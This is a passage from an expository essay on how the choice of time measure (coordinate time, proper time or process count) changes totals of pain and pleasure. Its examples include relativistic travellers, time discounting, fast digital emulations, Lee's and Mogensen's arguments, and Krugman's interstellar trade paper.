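The advantage is real but of little practical use. No machine would survive the ring, where the acceleration is 10¹⁸ g. Some electronics in artillery shells can withstand about 10,000 g, but at that acceleration a γ of 2 requires a circle with a radius 18 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A message from the rim to the centre would take two and a half hours. Gentler arrangements make the difference in proper time trivial. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, so if half of a mind were in such a satellite and the other half on Earth, their proper times would differ by about a second after eighty years.

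A mind whose halves fly apart does worse still. Suppose one half stays on Earth while the other travels to the star and back at 0.8c, which takes ten years by the clock at home and six by the ship's. On the way out, a message sent from home one second after departure gets its reply nine seconds after departure, the next reply arrives at 81 seconds, and each exchange takes nine times as long as the last. Between one second after departure and one second before the reunion, the halves could complete only 16 exchanges, so if each step needed the other half's answer, the mind would get through 16 steps in ten years. If the halves went on thinking without waiting, it would be hard to call them one mind, and each would have its own well-defined proper time.

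A supporter of the proper-time view can also choose a path, just as physicists who need one time for an extended body pick a reference point, such as its centre of mass. The choice of path is a convention, as is the choice of what counts as a step.

A causal order is also not enough to make a single mind. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) examines systems that straddle a one-way boundary, such as the horizon of a black hole. If half of a mind falls through the horizon, the half outside can still send it messages but can never get a reply. Events outside still precede the events inside that they influence, so one could go on counting steps along a causal chain that crosses the horizon. But the two-way exchange on which many theories base the unity of a mind has stopped, even if the machinery on both sides still works. The paper draws no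 conclusion about whether the original mind survives. Anyone who measures an experience by its steps therefore needs a separate rule for when the steps still belong to one subject.

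## How the choice of time measure changes sums of pain and pleasure

Psychologists and economists often measure how bad a pain is by adding up its intensity from moment to moment. If the intensity is constant, the total is intensity multiplied by duration. Lee mentions 1997 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who call this total "experienced utility" to distinguish it from the value people put on the episode when they look back. Pleasures add up the same way with the opposite sign, so the method can give a total for a whole life.

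Adding up over time requires a decision about which time to use, and the three views of duration lead to three totals. With I for the intensity at each moment, t for coordinate time, τ for the sufferer's proper time and f for her process rate (1 for an ordinary brain), the totals are:

- Frame-time view: ∫ I dt
- Proper-time view: ∫ I dτ
- Process-count view: ∫ I f dτ

The proper-time and process-count totals differ only for minds that run faster or slower than a brain. For those minds, the disagreement is about the amount of pain as well as what to call its length.

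### What relativity does to a total

A pain summed over proper time has the same total in every frame, because what happens at each point of the sufferer's worldline, and how much proper time passes between any two points, do not depend on the frame. If a traveller moving at 0.8c relative to Earth has a headache, and one of her nerves fires 50 times a second by ship's time, the nerve fires only 30 times a second in the Earth's frame. But the headache lasts 5/3 as long in that frame, so the number of firings is the same in both.

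The sum of a pain over coordinate time, unlike its sum over proper time, depends on the frame, because a traveller's headache lasts longer in some frames than in others. A utilitarian who used coordinate time could make the world's misery look larger or smaller by choosing a different frame.

Proper time solves that problem, but it doesn't restore a fact about how much pain there is *at one time*. Suppose Anna lives on Earth and Ben lives on a planet four light-years away, at rest relative to Earth. Each has a migraine that lasts a day, and in the Earth's frame the two migraines start together. In a frame moving from Earth towards Ben's planet at 0.6c, γ is 1.25, and the time between the two starts is

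γ(Δt − vΔx/c²) = 1.25 × (0 − 0.6 × 4) = −3 years.

Ben's migraine starts three years before Anna's in that frame. In a frame moving the other way at the same speed, it starts three years after hers. If both migraines have an intensity of one unit, and a pain-hour is an hour of pain at that intensity, every frame gives the same proper-time total of 48 pain-hours. But Anna and Ben are ill on the same day in the Earth's frame, while in the moving frames their migraines don't overlap.

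Someone who adds up all the pain in history can ignore the disagreement between frames about the order of events, since the order of the pains doesn't affect the sum. The disagreement matters to anyone whose ethics refers to how things stand at a moment. For example, an egalitarian might want people to be equally well off at each time. Anna and Ben are always equally well off in the Earth's frame but not in the moving frames. The obvious solution is to compare whole lives, which are the same in all frames.

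*The Subject in Subjective Time* describes the ordinary way of adding up welfare as stacking slices of the world, one for each moment, and notes that relativity takes away the single correct stack. The stack can be repaired. Any frame's slices will do, provided that each person's pain in a slice counts for 1/γ of its intensity, where γ is that person's time dilation factor in the frame. This works because dτ = dt/γ, so

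∫ I dτ = ∫ I (1/γ) dt.

The correction shrinks the pains of fast-moving people by just enough to cancel the extra time they take.

### Counting later pains for less

Economists often give a future benefit less weight the further off it is. Some of their reasons don't concern time itself, for example that people may be richer by then or may not be alive. *Pure time preference* means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later, and relativity poses a problem for it.

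Suppose a charity discounts future pain at 3 per cent a year and has one dose of medicine to send to either Anna or Ben. Anna's migraine is 5 per cent more intense than Ben's. In the Earth's frame the two migraines start together, so Anna should get the medicine. In the frame moving towards Ben's planet, her migraine comes three years after his, so it is discounted by 1/1.03³, to 92 per cent. It then counts for only 96 per cent as much as Ben's, so he should get the medicine. At 0.99c the gap grows to 28 years and Ben's pain counts for more than twice as much as Anna's, a ratio that grows without limit as the frame's speed approaches that of light.

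At ordinary speeds, the choice of frame makes little difference for events at neighbouring stars. Stars near the Sun move at tens of kilometres a second relative to one another. Between two frames with a relative speed of 30 kilometres a second, the time separating events four light-years apart differs by about three and a half hours. For events on opposite sides of the galaxy it differs by ten years, which at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year takes a quarter off the weight of whichever pain comes later.

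In an online discussion, *Incompatibility of moral realism and time discounting*, one participant held that any sensible moral theory should prescribe the same actions whichever reference frame we use. Another doubted that the problem reaches beyond consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right or wrong. Many people believe we owe more to our own families than to strangers, and so already accept that different agents can have different aims. A defender of discounting could likewise say that each agent should discount in her own frame.

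This is consistent, but much odder than favouring one's family. Two charity workers passing each other in space, with the same information and the same concern for Anna and Ben, could be right to help different patients because they are moving relative to each other. If one fired her engine and matched the other's velocity, she would have to change her mind about whom to help.

Discounting by the patient's own clock avoids the choice of frame, but it can give identical injuries very different weights. *The cryonics reductio against pure time preference* recounts an example by the economist Tyler Cowen, in which we build a spaceship that travels at close to the speed of light. Because its crew will probably not stop until the distant future, a discounter has little reason to worry about whether its brakes work. With Langevin's numbers, the crew return after 200 years on Earth and two on board.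 At 3 per cent a year, a fatal landing would count for 1/369 of its full weight by the Earth's clocks and for 94 per cent of it by the ship's clock. But if the crash also injures a spectator on the landing field, her injury has to be discounted over 200 years, and an identical injury to a crew member at the same place and time would have almost 350 times the weight.

A forum post called *Moral relativity*, apparently not meant seriously, proposes a third measure, which discounts an event by the proper time a clock would record while moving steadily from here and now to that event. All frames agree on this quantity, but it is smaller for events farther away in space, so a discounter would have to care more about distant people. For a pain on Earth in ten years' time, the proper time is ten years, and the pain keeps 74 per cent of its weight. For a pain six light-years away, also ten years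 from now in the Earth's frame, the proper time is √(100 − 36) = 8 years, and the pain keeps 79 per cent. A pain ten light-years away at that same time would keep all of its weight. People who discount the future would not want this result, and the simplest way to avoid it is to give up pure time preference.

### An hour of pain at a thousand times the speed

Without discounting, relativity leaves both the proper-time total and the process-count total intact, and the dispute between them depends on f, the speed at which a mind runs. Suppose an emulation in constant pain runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. One hour of its pain by the wall clock contains as many steps as a thousand hours of human pain. If it instead has only as many steps of pain as a human has in an hour, its pain lasts 3.6 seconds.

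| Sufferer, with pain of one unit | Proper-time total (pain-hours) | Process-count total (pain-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, for an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Fast emulation, for an hour by the wall clock | 1 | 1,000 |
| Fast emulation, for 3.6 seconds by the wall clock | 0.001 | 1 |

A doctor who can relieve either the emulation or 900 humans for the next hour should choose the emulation on the process-count view, but on the proper-time view she should choose the humans even if there were only two of them.

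The choice of time measure also matters for happy minds. If the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, then on the process-count view it doesn't matter how fast a charity runs its happy emulations, because each dollar buys the same number of steps. On the proper-time view, each dollar buys a thousand times as much happiness at a thousandth of human speed as at human speed, so the charity should slow the emulations down as far as it can without ending their experience. Few people would expect the best use of a computer to be running a happy mind as slowly as possible.

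A commenter in the discussion *Utilitarianism and relativity realism* raises a similar problem. Unless we count good and bad events per unit of subjective time, anyone could greatly improve a simulated universe by adding code that slows it down whenever its inhabitants are happy. Suppose Simone experiences twenty happy years at an intensity of +1 and twenty miserable years at −1. At a constant speed, the total is zero on either view. If engineers instead run the happy years at human speed and the miserable ones a thousand times faster, her misery lasts about a week of proper time. On the proper-time view, her total then rises from zero to almost that of twenty years of unbroken happiness, although she notices no change and remembers as much misery as before.

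A supporter of the proper-time view can accept this. If a week of misery is less misery than twenty years of it, then the engineers have spared Simone a great deal, and it doesn't matter that she failed to notice, since people can fail to notice how long they have suffered. The supporter would also have to say that Simone's memories of twenty bad years are misleading. This position is consistent, but it is hard to hold while imagining the life from Simone's point of view.

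### Lee's doubled hour

Lee's argument for counting the mind's own time doesn't rely on computers or simulations. In his example, you must choose between two hour-long sessions of pain with the same constant intensity. Just before one of them, something will uniformly double the speed of the neural processing in your brain. You know that this session will be, in some sense, exactly like two hours of the same pain under normal circumstances. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the normal hour, and most people would probably agree. He adds in a footnote that a subjectively shorter pain would be preferable in this respect even if it took longer by the clock.

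The proper-time view cannot explain this preference, since it assigns one pain-hour to each session. The process-count view assigns them one and two respectively. Lee does not take this as support for the process-count view, however, because he thinks the preference depends on *phenomenal duration*, a built-in felt length that he denies experiences have. If phenomenal duration existed, a doubled hour would feel twice as long as a normal one, just as a hotter bath feels hotter.

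Lee bases part of his case against phenomenal duration on illusions. In a series of identical flashes or tones, one that differs from the rest seems to last longer. If a single felt length governed all of experience, making a sound seem longer should also make whatever the person sees at the same time seem longer. But in experiments that Lee cites, an odd sound didn't make a simultaneous visual flicker look slower. This is evidence against a single felt length in ordinary brains, but it doesn't bear directly on the doubled hour, where everything speeds up together.

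Lee's main argument for the atomic view is that, although signals from a melody reach the brain one after another, hearing the notes *as* a sequence requires the brain to combine the traces of earlier and later notes into one representation that carries the whole pattern at once. On this view, a longer stretch of conscious life is only a series of atoms, with no felt length beyond what each atom presents.

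Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, such that a one-second event is for Slowly what a two-second event is for Quickly. Both suffer five minutes of equally intense pain. Their pains match at every instant, so on Lee's account there is arguably no intrinsic difference between them. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes, and if he thinks back he may judge that the pain has gone on longer, but these facts concern mental states other than the pain. The same reasoning applies to one ordinary person at different times. Five minutes of constant pain matches fifteen minutes of it if we pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 3t of the longer. Lee concludes that the two don't differ in what they are like.

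The remaining measure is how long the pain seems to have lasted when the sufferer looks back. Lee admits that this is a poor measure of suffering. If you were facing an hour of pain, it would be little comfort to hear that someone would make it seem short afterwards. Some anaesthetics are said to work by preventing patients from remembering pain, and people find this disturbing because the pain still happens. An impression of length can also change within moments, or be missing altogether if the pain was too disorienting. Lee accepts these problems. He says that nothing we can introspect contradicts his view, and that our belief in a difference between five minutes of pain and an hour of it is a theoretical assumption. He warns hedonists, who judge outcomes by their quantities of pleasure and pain, that their theory may be ill-defined.

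If Lee is right, supporters of the process-count view can no longer say that the doubled hour is worse because it feels longer. Supporters of the proper-time view have the same problem, since on his account nobody feels the difference between five minutes and fifteen either. Both can still hold that more pain is worse even if the amount is not felt, but then how the pain feels no longer helps to decide whether to measure the amount by clocks or by steps.

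### Could a faster stream of experience hurt more?

Mogensen looks for a feature of a sped-up mind that would make its pain worse. One candidate is the speed of thought, which Phillips uses to explain why accidents seem to happen in slow motion. Mogensen finds this explanation of the feeling plausible, but he doubts that a toothache gets worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster relative to the outside world. Racing thoughts might make her panic, which could make the pain worse, but that would be a change in intensity rather than duration.

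Another candidate is the rate at which experiences succeed one another. Some psychologists think that conscious perception consists of discrete frames, like a film. In one experiment that Mogensen describes, people watched a stream of lines in which some were shifted sideways. Two opposite shifts within 450 milliseconds cancelled out, so the viewers saw neither. When there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain gathers information in separate windows and updates what the person sees after each one. If a frame is the natural unit of experience, an emulation that goes through a thousand times as many frames in an hour might seem to have a thousand times as much pain.

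Mogensen argues that we can't measure how bad a pain is just by counting frames, because a mind could be conscious continuously. If we say that such a mind has one long experience between waking and falling asleep, then counting frames would make eight hours of pain no worse for it than one second. So anyone who thinks frames matter has to explain why dividing up a pain makes it worse.

He considers two explanations. The first relies on the claim, which some philosophers accept, that a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness equals the square of intensity, and a pain alternates between intensities of 9 and 1. A mind with fine time resolution feels both levels, so the total badness is 81 + 1 = 82. A mind with coarse resolution might feel two moments at the average intensity of 5, so the total is 25 + 25 = 50. Finer time resolution could then make a varying pain worse,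 but it would make no difference to a steady one.

The second explanation supposes that there are gaps between frames in which the person feels nothing. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, packing the bursts more tightly can make the pain at most 1 + y/x times worse. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 70, the limit is 3.3. For a million-fold speedup to make a pain a million times worse, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives, or about a seventeenth of a second a day. Mogensen points out that this explanation is a version of the view that clock time matters, because the pain gets worse by filling more of each hour. *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with noticing that the limit disappears if the bursts are instantaneous, since any number of them would then fit into a second, but it calls this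 unlikely.

These arguments leave the process-count view without an explanation of why speed adds pain. They don't refute it, since a supporter could hold that the link between the number of steps and the amount of pain needs no further explanation. Mogensen says he has no proof that a better theory doesn't exist.

### Simone's lifetime total

The example of Simone's two runs is supposed to have an obvious answer that doesn't depend on a theory. Mogensen isolates the part of a person's lifetime welfare that depends only on what her experiences are like. Many people naturally think this part is the same whether Simone's run takes one hour or forty years. If it is, the best explanation seems to be that pains and pleasures count according to how long they feel, not how long they take. Mogensen grants this inference for the sake of argument, but denies that this part of her welfare is the same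 in both runs.

One reason to think the pain equally bad in each run is that Simone could not tell which run she was in. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus a false memory of having suffered for the previous five. By the end, the sufferers can't tell the two apart, but the one-minute pain is plainly less bad. So the experiences have to match throughout, which requires a rule about which moments to compare. As the discussion of Poincaré showed, matching moments by proper-time clocks assumes that clock time is what counts, while matching them by how far along Simone is in her life assumes that it isn't. If any matching were allowed, one second of uniform pain would be as bad as two.

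A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* wondered whether the last step is a trick. The numbers from 0 to 1 can also be matched one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 2, even though the second range is twice as long. Mogensen replied that his test requires more than a matching, because the sufferer must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart. This is a fair answer, since he was only showing that two pains can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

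The other argument for equal totals is that both runs carry out the same computation, and a Turing machine's computation has no duration. The conclusion doesn't follow because, as Mogensen replies, a model without time leaves out something that conscious experience plainly has. Another reader made a point that is harder to answer, because it accepts that time matters. Changing a processor's clock speed changes only the delay between rounds of signals, not how fast the signals travel through the circuits, and that delay may matter as little as a spell of unconsciousness.

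Suppose that signals need a fifth of a nanosecond to settle at each step. A trillion steps take 1,000 seconds at a billion steps a second and 10,000 seconds at a hundred million steps a second, but the circuits are active for only 200 seconds in either case. If pain occurs only while they are active, the slow run contains no more of it than the fast one, even when measured by proper time. Counting active time would therefore give the same result as counting steps for any two runs on the same chip. The results would differ on a chip with faster circuits, where each step takes less time to settle. This approach also assumes that experience lapses during pauses of a few billionths of a second. Nerve cells spend most of their time not firing, yet few people conclude that pain is absent for most of the time a person seems to feel it.

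Another argument, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Jason Schukraft, draws an analogy with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and one finds it more painful, the painfulness matters, not the voltage. In the same way, the argument goes, felt duration should matter rather than clock time. Mogensen replies that the argument compares the wrong things. The voltage corresponds to how long a hand touches the stove, and the painfulness corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts afterwards. The sensation matters and the contact doesn't, but a clock can still time the sensation.

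In 2020, Schukraft estimated a 70 per cent probability that animals' rates of experience differ in morally relevant ways. Mogensen prefers 10 to 30 per cent, though he says the figure is not well considered. He infers that we should give somewhat less weight to small, fast animals such as the pied flycatcher, and more to slow ones such as the leatherback turtle, which sees a light flashing only 15 times a second as steady. He also infers that we should give much less weight to fast digital minds.

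When someone is unsure which time measure matters, the weight she gives a fast mind's pain depends on the unit she uses to average over the possibilities. Suppose she gives the process-count view a probability of 20 per cent and the proper-time view 80 per cent. If her unit is an hour of human pain, an hour of pain in an emulation running a thousand times faster counts for 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 200 human hours. If her unit is the emulation's hour, the human's hour counts for 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8 of it, so the emulation's pain is only a quarter worse than the human's. Neither unit is obviously right. Someone can therefore be fairly sure that clock time is what counts and still treat fast minds as important.

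### Measuring per unit of subject

The most developed reply to Mogensen is in *The Subject in Subjective Time*. It begins with a game called Roy from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade, someone lifts a headset off you, and you remember that your whole life up to now was a few minutes of play. The author compares three versions of the game:

- Your brain ran faster, and you really lived through all those decades.
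- You played an ordinary game for a few minutes.
- You played for a few minutes with implanted memories of decades that never happened.

If the average feeling was the same, a proper-time total gives the life in the sped-up game the same weight as a few minutes of pleasure or pain in an arcade. Yet that life seems to matter far more to you.

It is hard to say how it differs from the implanted memories, because the player feels the same on waking in both cases. The author doesn't think later judgement can settle how bad an experience was. In the author's example, a surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic offers you one drug that paralyses you and another that wipes your memory. Few people would find this reassuring, even if they were certain to suffer no trauma afterwards.

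The author's solution is to distinguish two ways of thinking about welfare. On the *container view*, pain and pleasure are what matters, and people are the vessels that hold them. On the *subject view*, people matter in the first place, and pain is bad because it is bad *for* someone. A supporter of the container view asks how much pain there is in the world, and adding up over clock time seems a natural way to answer. A supporter of the subject view asks how much pain happens to a given amount of subject. If a mind that runs twice as fast puts twice as much subject into each second, the total is not ∫ E(t) dt but

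∫ E(t) T′(t) dt,

where E is how good or bad the experience is at time t and T′ is the rate at which the subject unfolds.

This formula has the same form as the one that corrects a sum over time slices in relativity. For a traveller with an ordinary brain, T′ is 1/γ. For an emulation on the traveller's ship it is f/γ, which gives the process-count total. The factor 1/γ is needed if all frames are to give the same total for the same headache, but they agree whether or not f is included. Relativity therefore requires the correction for motion but not the one for processing speed, so the thesis needs a separate justification for the latter.

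The argument rests on an idea about which thoughts make up the subject. When Mogensen says that faster thinking doesn't make a pain worse, we probably imagine a racing mind. If we sped up someone's thoughts one kind at a time, it would at first seem to her that her mind was racing. At some point, it would instead seem that the world had gone into slow motion. It is then natural to say that the thoughts we have just sped up are the ones that *are* her, and that their speed determines T′.

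In conversation with the author, Mogensen asked why we should identify with our thoughts and not our feelings. Most of what we care about seems to lie in our feelings, and a thinking machine without them looks hollow. If the subject is a stream of feeling, the speed of thought no longer sets its rate. The author concedes much of this but falls back on a claim about measurement. The amount of water that has gone through a pipe depends on the speed of flow as well as the pipe's cross-section. The author suggests that a level of happiness is less like the cross-section than like the kind of fluid in the pipe, so how much happiness there has been depends on how fast the mind was running.

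The comparison explains what the process-count view would measure and shows that experience can be treated as a flow, but not that it is one. We can check a pipe's rate of flow by collecting and weighing the water that comes out. Nobody can do this with happiness, so there is no independent check on the decision to count a faster mind's pleasure for more. The author lists similar worries, including that the part of the mind that sets the rate of consciousness may not be the part that explains changes in our sense of time. Static mental states are a further problem. If an unchanging ache lasted one minute in one mind and two in another, with no processing in either, the two-minute ache would surely be worse, but the step count would be the same for both.

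The author admits that he gives the intuition more weight than the theory. He could not accept half a second of agony that spanned a million subjective years in place of one ordinary second of the same agony. His time perception would have to speed up by a factor of about 60 trillion, far more than the literature on digital minds considers, but the example would work nearly as well with a subjective day instead of a million years.

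### Interest on a voyage

Another source of confusion about sums is that a length of time can matter both for what it contains and for what it costs. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman 2010), a joke paper written in 1978 with serious reasoning, works out which clock a merchant should use. A merchant on the planet Trantor buys a cargo, carries it to Earth, trades it for Earth goods and sells them at home. The voyage is worth making if it brings in more than the initial cost plus interest, and the interest depends on whether the years are counted by the ship's clock or by clocks on the planets.

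Suppose the round trip is the traveller's flight at 0.8c, which takes ten years at home and six on board, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. To break even, a cargo that cost 100 credits has to bring in 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, by the planet's clocks, but only 100 × 1.05⁶, or about 134, by the ship's clock. A voyage that brings in 150 therefore makes a profit by the ship's clock and a loss by the planet's, and Krugman insists that both cannot be right.

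Krugman argues that interest should be calculated using the planets' clocks, because interest reflects what else the merchant could have done with the money. The merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor instead of the cargo, and that bond will be worth 163 credits when the ship gets back, however little time has passed on board. He calls this the First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade. It holds even if the merchant never comes back, as long as somebody travels in the other direction, because the merchant can sell the bond on Earth to a traveller bound for Trantor, who will pay for the value it will have on arrival.

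The result depends on the two planets sharing an inertial frame, and it shows why discounting money avoids the problem with pure time preference. The bond is on a planet, and its location determines which frame to use. No such alternative investment determines whether the charity should help Anna or Ben.

The interest a merchant gives up during a voyage depends on how much time passes on the planets, while the time the merchant experiences is measured by the ship's clock. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), a blog post about Krugman's paper, describes someone who leaves a penny in a savings account, takes a very fast flight and comes home a billionaire, though hardly any time has passed for her. At 5 per cent interest, a penny takes about 520 years to become a billion dollars, and at 0.999998c about one year would pass for her on board. Everyone she knew has died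 by the time she returns, and although she has the money, she hasn't had 520 years of pleasure from it.

The same division applies to digital minds. Lee notes that an objectively longer pain might be more inconvenient because it takes up more of one's day, however long it feels. A reader of *The Subject in Subjective Time* wrote that he cares about both kinds of time because he cares about his own state and the state of the world, and would be sorry to miss a chance to change the world. If the fast prisoner in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example had children, she would miss four years of their lives if the court counted calendar years, but almost nothing if it counted her own. To make her sentence match a human's both in what she lives through and in what she misses, the court would have to run her at human speed.
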